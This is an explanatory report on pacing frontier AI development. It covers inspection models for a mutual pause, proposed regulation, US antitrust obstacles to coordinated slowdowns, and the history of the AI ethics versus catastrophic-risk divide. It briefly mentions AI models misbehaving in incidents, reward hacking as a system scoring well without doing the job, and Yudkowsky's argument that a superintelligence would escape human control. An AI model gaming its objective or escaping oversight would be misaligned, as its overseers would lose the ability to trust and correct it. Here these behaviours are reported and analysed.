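Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long inspections can sustain such a pause. In his example, one country is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's knowledge, and it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. If both countries pause, the leader therefore has 12 months to discover and respond to a secret advance by the follower.

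This response window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so the follower's own research capacity doubles every year. After both countries have kept to a pause for two years, the follower is as far behind as before, but it could reach the leader's level faster, in 5.74 months.

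If the leader has less time to respond, it has to detect cheating sooner, which requires more inspections. The agreement is worth keeping only while those inspections cost no more than each country gains from it. In Gan's example, this stops being true once the leader has less than 6.89 months to respond, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

Halving the cost of inspections extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If both countries carry out matching safety research that each can verify, the pause can last 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting. Neither improvement alone would make the pause last Plan A's five years. Freezing the number of chips would address the cause more directly, but would also mean giving up other uses of the chips.

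The months in Gan's example depend on assumed payoffs and a scenario, not on measurements of either country. He also assumes that the follower always takes 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that time shrank too, the agreement could fail sooner. The general lesson is that inspections that are good enough at the start of a pause may not be good enough two years later. This is more reliable than the specific months because it requires only that computing power keeps growing.

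Counting chips also doesn't detect better training methods, so a country could keep every chip where inspectors expect it and still advance. A commenter from METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), preferred perplexity to computing power alone as a basis for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. Inspections can also expose military secrets. Gan's model accounts for the resources that inspections use but not for this risk, so a country worried about its secrets might give up on an agreement earlier than the model predicts.

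### A law for every company

A law can bind companies that would never sign an agreement, and a large enough fine makes being careful the better choice for a developer even if it doesn't trust its rivals. Amodei turned to this approach on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he considers law the only way to make the whole industry comply.

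Under his proposal, the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. Companies would have to host embedded evaluators and publicly disclose serious incidents. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend that wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that federal law would set a minimum, that states could be stricter in many areas, and that a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

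The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement and would give people time to study a new model before it helped build another. A company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, each too small to trigger the waiting period. A regulator would therefore need to add these improvements up, and would also need someone inside the company to check what the newest model was being used for.

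Anthropic has begun a trial in which it waits 14 days after training its most advanced new models before using them to improve the next generation. The trial can show whether the rule is workable, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for the law, so the trial provides little evidence of what a developer would lose by waiting 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while continuing smaller research projects.

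Laws are slow to pass, as Amodei conceded in September when he asked companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. A regulator may also lack the expertise to judge a new model, which is one reason evaluators and a standards body would be useful even with a law in place. An American law applies to foreign developers only when they do business in the United States.

### Developers outside the agreement

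An agreement could probably hold even if some companies didn't join. If the danger comes from the most capable model, a company far below the agreed limit doesn't add to it yet. A company close behind the leaders, such as Meta, is a bigger problem because it would soon have the most capable model if the others stopped.

Customers could make it less profitable for a developer to stay outside a joint limit. If governments and large firms bought only models that met the common standard, a developer that ignored it would lose sales, as manufacturers that used leaded solder did in Europe. This would work poorly against a company that used its best models mainly for its own research.

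A limit on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, would have to apply before the weights are published. After that, an evaluator inside the company can't see what others do with the copies, and pausing development wouldn't bring them back. Published weights also help companies that are behind, because they can build on a strong model without paying to train it. But independent researchers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which makes some of its dangers easier to check.

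### China and the United States

Amodei wants China to join an eventual agreement, but he also wants democracies to keep as large a lead over China as possible, partly by restricting its access to advanced chips. He thinks a global agreement on pace is unlikely and, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, that a lead would give democracies room to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude China from global governance.

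Gan's model supports part of Amodei's case. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Keeping the follower short of chips therefore makes cheating easier to deter. But the follower has to want an agreement, and China has little reason to accept one that seems designed to keep it behind. The Toda Peace Institute, commenting on an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that coordination among democracies can't be enough if the risks are as large as he says. It wants the United Nations to begin work on verification, and it wants a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

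Slowing down without China could even increase the danger. Gan finds that if the follower keeps racing, making the leader's companies wait before using new models for research lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. Such a rule slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, and the follower can then catch up. Amodei's waiting period is such a rule. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A few 90-day waits could therefore use up much of that lead. Gan's result depends on the follower not slowing down at all, which is a reason to pair a domestic limit with talks. The incident hotline that the United States and China have agreed to set up is a modest start.

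The US administration could help make a joint limit hold. Companies may need its help to agree legally on a pace of development, and they can't negotiate an inspection treaty with China themselves. But the administration has opposed a slowdown. Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes" and answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, but most of the leading developers are American.

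### Investors and the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the companies' leaders couldn't deliver a slowdown even if they all wanted one, because investors and states are also committed to speed. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. A company with obligations that large needs its revenue to keep growing. Governments that fear foreign rivals face similar pressure, so the researchers argue that nobody is in a position to refuse to keep up the pace.

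The first public test of Anthropic's investors is weak evidence against this. When Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, eleven days after the company's stock market debut, its shares rose 15.9 percent. They may have risen for other reasons, since the essay announcing the delay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software. Investors who accept a six-week delay might react very differently to a two-year one.

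Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as an identifiable person being able to detect a problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and undo the damage, and having something to lose by failing to act. They argue that in AI these abilities are divided among different parties. Companies build the systems, evaluators check them, and no outsider has the authority to stop them. They propose eventually giving that authority to an independent supervisor, first by contract and later by law.

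Under one proposal, each company would for now only publish who can stop a system, who outside the company checks its decisions, and how long it takes to build a model compared with checking one. A company could do this alone without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. Its proponents coded fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the emergency halt on a stock exchange, and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule. But people tend to remember the mechanisms that grew, so the pattern doesn't show how often small first steps fail to grow. Publication also wouldn't change a company's incentives unless customers, courts or legislators acted on what they read.

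## Is it legal for competitors to agree to slow down?

Several of these proposals ask rival companies to agree to develop less than they otherwise would. In most industries, such an agreement would be illegal. Competition law (called antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to give their customers less, and a good purpose often doesn't make such an agreement legal.

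The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban ordinary business contracts, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. The Supreme Court has therefore long held that the law forbids only unreasonable restraints, and courts mainly use two tests to identify them.

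In most antitrust cases, courts apply the rule of reason, under which a judge or jury weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The per se rule instead makes an agreement illegal whatever the reasons for it, so proving that the agreement exists is enough. This rule covers agreements that almost always hurt customers, such as those that fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output.

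If the only three bakeries in a town agree to bake less bread, they can charge more for each loaf. An agreement to pause AI development has a similar form. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Subscribers might keep paying the same price for models that improve more slowly. The developers' motive would be very different from the bakers', but motive is irrelevant under the per se rule.

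Whether an agreement is legal depends heavily on its terms. The law firm Holland & Knight distinguishes a joint promise to slow down from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend.

### Would safety count as a defence?

A court might decide not to apply the per se rule to a pause. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule because sports teams have to agree on some things, such as the number of players, or there would be no game to sell. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead's longer paper on the subject, adds that courts may also decline to apply the rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, as they would with an AI pause. But AI companies, unlike football teams, can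 sell their products without agreeing on anything, and the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

A safety argument may not help under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their profession.

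The case is awkward for AI developers because their main argument for a pause is that competition is dangerous. Under the rule of reason, courts weigh benefits to competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe is not one. Developers could argue instead that people will buy more AI products if they trust the industry, but this would support a common safety test better than a halt to development.

Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI, because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The distinction isn't perfect, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. He thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, but lawyers could hardly promise a company that leniency.

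Losing an antitrust case would be expensive, because anyone who proves that a violation cost them money can recover three times the loss. Suppose that 10 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a court finds that an illegal pause made those subscriptions worth 10 percent less for a year. The loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, so a friendly federal administration can't rule out a lawsuit.

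### Which kinds of cooperation are riskiest?

The table arranges Felstead's judgements from the least risky to the most.

| What the companies do | Risk under US antitrust law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each pauses by itself | very low | there is no agreement |
| Share safety research and reports of incidents | low | the benefits probably outweigh the harms |
| Test one another's models | low, but higher for unreleased models | access may reveal commercial plans |
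| Sign separate contracts with a common auditor | considerable | one company's failed test stops the others |
| Sign a formal agreement to pause | high | it resembles an agreement to restrict output |

A company that pauses alone is legally safe only if it made the decision independently. OpenAI and Anthropic could defend their partial pauses of August 2026 as independent decisions, because each pause followed incidents involving the company's own models.

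Companies that share safety research risk breaking antitrust law if they also exchange release dates, future prices or product plans. This information can let rivals compete less hard without an agreement to do so. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the models were already on sale, so the companies learned little about each other's plans. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but it would also show each company what its rival was about to sell.

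In the common-auditor version of coordinated pausing, each company signs only with the auditor, but it still promises to stop in response to a rival's test result. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* suggests that an independent auditor and objective tests would make it easier to argue for rule-of-reason treatment. An auditor with wide discretion over when all the companies must stop would be harder to defend.

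Even OpenAI's charter could raise a legal problem. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it. Stopping might count as OpenAI's own decision, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and the two companies would then have an agreement under which one of them withdraws from the market.

### Why a credible pause is easier to attack in court

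Companies could assure one another that they will slow down by making a firm commitment, accepting a duty to notify the others of dangerous results, allowing inspections, and penalizing anyone who cheats. Felstead points out that all of these measures would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague statement of support for caution is legally safer, but gives rivals little reason to slow down.

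Companies might partly avoid the problem by responding to one another without agreeing to anything. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain pacing this way. American courts generally don't treat such mutual adjustment as a conspiracy. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that rested mainly on the similar behavior of telephone companies.

But real companies can't see much of one another's progress before a release, and an arrangement to share it could become evidence against them. Public statements are risky too. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A plaintiff could describe such a statement as an offer, and a rival's public reply as acceptance.

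### The lawsuit of September 2026

Four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) on 18 September 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs are the lawyer Cheyenne Hunt, the Florida attorneys Charles Buist and Nick Spetsas, and Christine Bullock, a California resident. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States.

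They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that they did so largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They say the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Echoing the engineers' case, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

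The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency to regulate AI, or seeking an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Hunt says the companies reached their deal just as lawmakers were close to passing binding rules, and that they can rewrite it whenever they like. The plaintiffs therefore share some of the fears behind the slowdown, but want the government to decide on it.

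Hunt also says the companies had been meeting privately since July to plan a response to pressure for regulation. The accounts of the suit don't describe her evidence. OpenAI had already announced its work with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, but planning common tests is different from agreeing on a pace of development.

The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to show that there was an agreement at all. None of the public replies to Amodei set a speed, a date or a limit on capability. Altman promised to host outside evaluators, but a company can do that without producing less. The plaintiffs would also have to separate any harm to subscribers from the effects of pauses that companies made after their own models misbehaved.

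The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to split off its part of the case and invoke arbitration, a private alternative to court, and the plaintiffs opposed this (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company split off, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies broke the law. The suit gives their lawyers a reason to object to anything more specific than Amodei's essay, even if it fails.

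### Do developers need a waiver?

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, talks between the companies, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules, but that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or "an anti-trust exemption" to start giving one another confidence in their safety work. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes both men.

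Altman and Amodei may have been talking about different things. Each company can hire evaluators, publish its safety practices and pause its own training without a waiver, so Altman is right that some of the work can begin. Amodei also wanted companies to agree on limits to development. Holland & Knight note that such limits could restrict computing power for training or the use of AI to improve AI, and that each kind raises its own antitrust questions. On Felstead's analysis, Amodei has good reason to want government help before agreeing to them. The capability limits Altman proposed in November would face the same difficulty if companies adopted them by private agreement.

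Amodei's remark about a waiver could help either side in court. The plaintiffs can argue that it shows he knew coordination might be illegal, while Anthropic can argue that he had not yet made a deal because he was still asking for permission to negotiate.

A company that doesn't want to slow down could also use antitrust law as an excuse. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation as early as 2024, which suggests its concern is real, but nobody outside the companies knows how many joint projects their lawyers have stopped.

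### Ways to make safety cooperation lawful

The quickest remedy would be for the Justice Department and the FTC to say which agreements they will allow. They published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included safety zones for agreements very unlikely to hurt competition, such as those between companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. An agreement among the leading AI developers would hardly have qualified.

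In 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint work on AI safety. Felstead wants new guidelines to specify when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. But guidelines don't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so new ones would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department may say that it doesn't currently intend to, say that it would, or decline to answer. A favourable reply isn't a promise not to sue later, and a refusal to answer could leave a company more worried than before.

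The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers firmer protection for joint research. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $240 million instead of $720 million in the subscription example. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, joint work on testing methods would probably qualify.

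The act probably would not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a product. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, last for a limited time, and follow a transparent process that others can review. The act also covers bodies that develop technical standards, which might help the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. However, it does not give participating companies the same protection as the body itself.

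Congress could instead create a safe harbour, a rule that certain conduct doesn't break the law. It did this for cybersecurity in 2015, when it let companies exchange information about digital threats without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for companies that share information or assistance to deal with risks from frontier models. The draft would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive behaviour. It would remove much of the legal risk from sharing incident reports, but its wording may not cover a promise to stop building something.

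Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already give the president a way to protect a voluntary agreement. It lets him consult companies and approve agreements that serve national defence, and it gives those who carry them out a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead suggests studying this provision further. It would be of little use under a president who opposes a slowdown.

A law that required developers to pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. The compulsory waiting period that Amodei proposed in November has this advantage over a private agreement with the same terms. Companies can also campaign for such a law together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, but wrote in June that there was no sign of it happening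 soon.

### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition in the EU. It lists agreements to limit production or technical development as examples. It applies to American companies when their agreement affects European customers. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

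Article 101 also makes an exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examine how European competition law might conflict with cooperation between AI developers and look for ways to reconcile the two.

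In 1999 the Commission approved an agreement by washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing their least efficient models. Buyers would save on their electricity bills, and everyone would benefit from less pollution. AI developers could cite this decision as a precedent, but they would find it harder to show what their own customers gained, because the main benefit of a pause would be a lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened.

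The EU also automatically exempts some joint research, under a regulation that says consumers gain from better research and from products that reach the market sooner. This could support shared work on safety techniques, but a pause would delay new products.

### The case against an exemption

Competitors that meet to discuss safety can easily move on to other subjects. Two developers might agree on a minimum price for their safest models, so that neither has to cut its safety budget. Or they might agree that one will concentrate on businesses and the other on consumers, to avoid duplicating work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* gives both as examples of agreements that American courts would likely condemn without considering the reasons for them. Customers would pay more even if the companies sincerely believed they were protecting the public.

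Cooperation can also worsen what it is meant to improve. In 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had used technical meetings to avoid competing on how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases. The cars met the legal standard, and the companies had the technology to exceed it but agreed not to. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, and Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. AI developers could likewise treat a common safety standard as the most that any of them needs to do.

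Felstead opposes a general exemption, partly because a few companies dominate the AI industry. He wants a narrow one, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Published terms and an expiry date would make abuse easier to notice and end. Evaluators inside the companies could also watch for abuse, if their contracts let them report to the antitrust authorities.

A narrow exemption would still leave some of the original problem. Engineers who meet to discuss a dangerous capability will sometimes need to mention when a model is due for release, and a company's lawyers would have to decide each time whether the exemption covered the conversation.

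## How did AI ethics and catastrophic-risk research become separate communities?

Catastrophic-risk researchers and AI ethics researchers have always been separate communities. They grew out of different worries, in different university departments and with different donors, and had little reason to deal with each other until about 2016. They began to quarrel once they were competing for the same public's attention.

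### Philosophers and engineers

The fear of losing control of machines is nearly as old as computing. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that as machines became more efficient, they would come closer to dominating people. Five years later the British mathematician I. J. Good described machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. But early predictions of human-level AI failed, and most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems. Baum (2018) recounts in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that many of them came to see talk of the distant future as a threat to their respectability.

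Philosophers helped revive the subject. Effective altruism is a movement that asks how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Some of its members are longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the distant future. If those future lives count as much as present ones and could vastly outnumber them, then even a small chance of extinction matters enormously. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this way of thinking about AI to a wide audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, went further and argued that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and kill everyone.

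*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* let engineers enter the field without accepting any of this. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the job. Another is how to keep a system that learns by trial and error from doing damage while it experiments. A company making household robots would want solutions to both, whatever its engineers thought about extinction.

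Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how these overlapping circles became an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined its online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology, joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student reads papers from the forums on how to make those models safer. Careers like this help explain why many catastrophic-risk researchers work for companies whose products they believe could be dangerous.

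A few rich donors paid for much of the growth. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed large sums to effective altruist causes through a grant-maker called the Future Fund, which offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed, the fund's staff resigned, and entrants learned that the prizes would probably never be paid. The organisers encouraged them to enter a similar contest run by Open Philanthropy, another large funder.

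Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can't say how unusual the catastrophic-risk community is. Most academic fields also have mentors, prizes and places to talk, but catastrophic-risk researchers stand out for building so much of this outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they left academia's drawbacks behind but may also have lost some of its strengths.

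### Fairness research

AI ethics began with systems that were already making decisions about people. Roytburg and Miller trace its ideas to applied ethics, critical theory (which examines how power shapes society), and science and technology studies (which looks at the social side of technical work). Journalists and civil rights advocates supplied many of its cases.

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict who would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the software had rated 45 percent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The company that made the software replied that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

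Both claims can be true at once. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of another will reoffend. A test catches 60 percent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It will still wrongly flag 40 percent of the people who won't reoffend in the first group and only 10 percent in the second. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect test can't be equally fair in all these ways when the groups reoffend at different rates. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters most, and computer scientists have no special authority to do so. This is one reason the field drew in lawyers, sociologists and philosophers.

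Two years later, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while all of them misclassified fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. They presented the work at the first meeting of the conference now called FAccT. The field's other main conference, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), also began in 2018. Catastrophic-risk researchers had no similar conference. In 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still could not find a peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety.

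### The argument of 2016

By 2016, rapid progress in machine learning had made present harms more visible and distant dangers more plausible. That summer Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that worrying about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples included racial bias in software like COMPAS. Many speakers at the AI events the White House sponsored that year also wanted to concentrate on the near term.

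Baum calls the two sides presentists and futurists, but his presentists were a much broader group than today's AI ethics communities. They included Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher who compared fears about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Oren Etzioni, who suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that it might. Ng thought the future was too uncertain to plan for, while Crawford was concerned about people whom AI was already harming. Many of the engineers whom Baum counts as presentists did not consider the social effects of AI part of their job.

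Ng's objection has lost much of its force as AI has improved, but Crawford's hasn't, because it doesn't depend on how soon powerful systems arrive. Baum also noticed that Crawford and the futurists were appealing to the same principle, that all lives matter equally. People oppose racial bias on that principle, and longtermists extend it to people not yet born, which can lead them to rank today's racial bias below the survival of humanity.

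### Gebru leaves Google

By 2020 Gebru was a leader of Google's ethical AI team. She, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper criticising the race to build ever larger language models. They pointed to the energy that training uses and the prejudices that models absorb from text on the web. They also warned that readers would find meaning in fluent sentences that a program had assembled without understanding them.

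Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the names of Google employees off it. She set conditions for staying, and in December the company announced that it had accepted her resignation, though Gebru says it fired her. Google argued that the paper ignored relevant research, but many people in AI ethics took the episode as proof that a company would not tolerate criticism of a product it was counting on. Two months later Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and worked on the paper.

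A year after leaving, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations among others, to work independently of the technology companies. Amodei, who also had misgivings about his employer, left OpenAI in the same month that Gebru left Google, and then founded Anthropic with several colleagues. These departures help explain why the two communities saw AI companies so differently. A catastrophic-risk researcher could hope to make a developer safer from within or to start a safer one, while ethics researchers had just seen at Google how little influence they might have inside a company.

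### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but none of the leading developers paused.

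The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* to support its claim that AI poses serious risks. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply nine days later. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media. But they thought the letter's talk of powerful digital minds was hype that drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose what they train their models on and holding them responsible for what their products do.

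People on both sides agreed that AI companies needed restraint, but they spent that spring arguing in public about the reasons. According to *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), the exchange made the tension between the two communities much more widely known.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the next statement, a single sentence saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads could sign easily because the statement did not require them to change anything.

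Their signatures gave the warning publicity, but made people who already distrusted the companies more suspicious of it. Bristow and colleagues note that corporations can profit from stories about powerful, hard-to-control AI, whether or not the stories are true. They also worry that when people sort themselves into two camps, those who believe in both kinds of harm become harder to notice, and each side more easily stereotypes the other.

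### How often do the two communities write together?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that used at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers on other subjects, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching terms came from one list, and as mixed if it had terms from both, which 609 papers did. They labeled each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined.

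Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, as the share of co-authorship ties that join two people from the same community. The share was 83.1 percent. It would be near 50 percent if people in two groups of about this size chose co-authors without regard to field, so researchers do seem to prefer working with their own community.

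However, the measure appears to leave out the 51 percent of authors who are mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers. These figures imply that for every 100 ties between the communities, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. If there are only two groups, 491 of the 591 ties stay within a community, or 83.1 percent, which exactly matches the published total.

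Roytburg and Miller must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to the nearer side. If they dropped them, the figure excludes half of the researchers, including those most likely to connect the two fields. If they assigned them, a person whose papers contained five safety terms and four ethics terms would count as a safety researcher, and her work with a pure safety researcher would count as evidence of separation.

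Another difficulty is that the labels and the ties come from the same papers. Two people who have written only two papers, both of them together, will always have the same label. This raises the figure even if neither cares about a colleague's field. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random and rewiring the ties, but neither check corrects for this.

Their claim about bridges between the fields is weaker. According to their abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of all bridging connections. But the figures in their table are for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors appear in 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random, the figure is still 86.4 percent. Almost any network with a few prolific members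 would show this pattern, so the result is very little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

Removing the best-connected authors is more informative. Without the top 400, about 9 percent of the network, ties between the communities fall from 16.9 to 9.3 percent of the total, so prominent researchers hold an unusually large share of them. Roytburg and Miller add that connections between the fields collapse much faster than in their comparison networks, but their table doesn't support this. After they remove 200 authors, the top 5 percent carry 50.8 percent of the chains in the real network, 47.5 percent with shuffled labels, and 18.3 percent with rewired ties.

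In an appendix to the preprint, Roytburg and Miller checked how many pairs of authors could be connected by a chain of at most five steps, where each step joins two people who have written a paper together.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| One from each community | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

Chance alone would be expected to connect 21.5 percent of the pairs made up of one ethics researcher and one safety researcher. The actual share is lower, so there is some distance between the fields. But an ethics researcher is slightly easier to connect with a safety researcher than with another ethics researcher, so the ethics side of this network looks more like scattered small groups than one closed group.

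Sorting by keywords also causes errors. The safety list includes "explainability" and everyday words like "testing" and "validation", while "transparency" is on the ethics list. A paper on how banks should explain a refused loan could therefore count as purely a safety paper. When Roytburg and Miller tried the lists on papers they had sorted by hand, the safety terms matched 41.3 percent of papers that weren't about safety, and the ethics terms matched 56 percent of those that weren't about ethics. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined which field each remaining paper was assigned to. These errors could make the divide look smaller or larger than it is.

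### What the conference papers leave out

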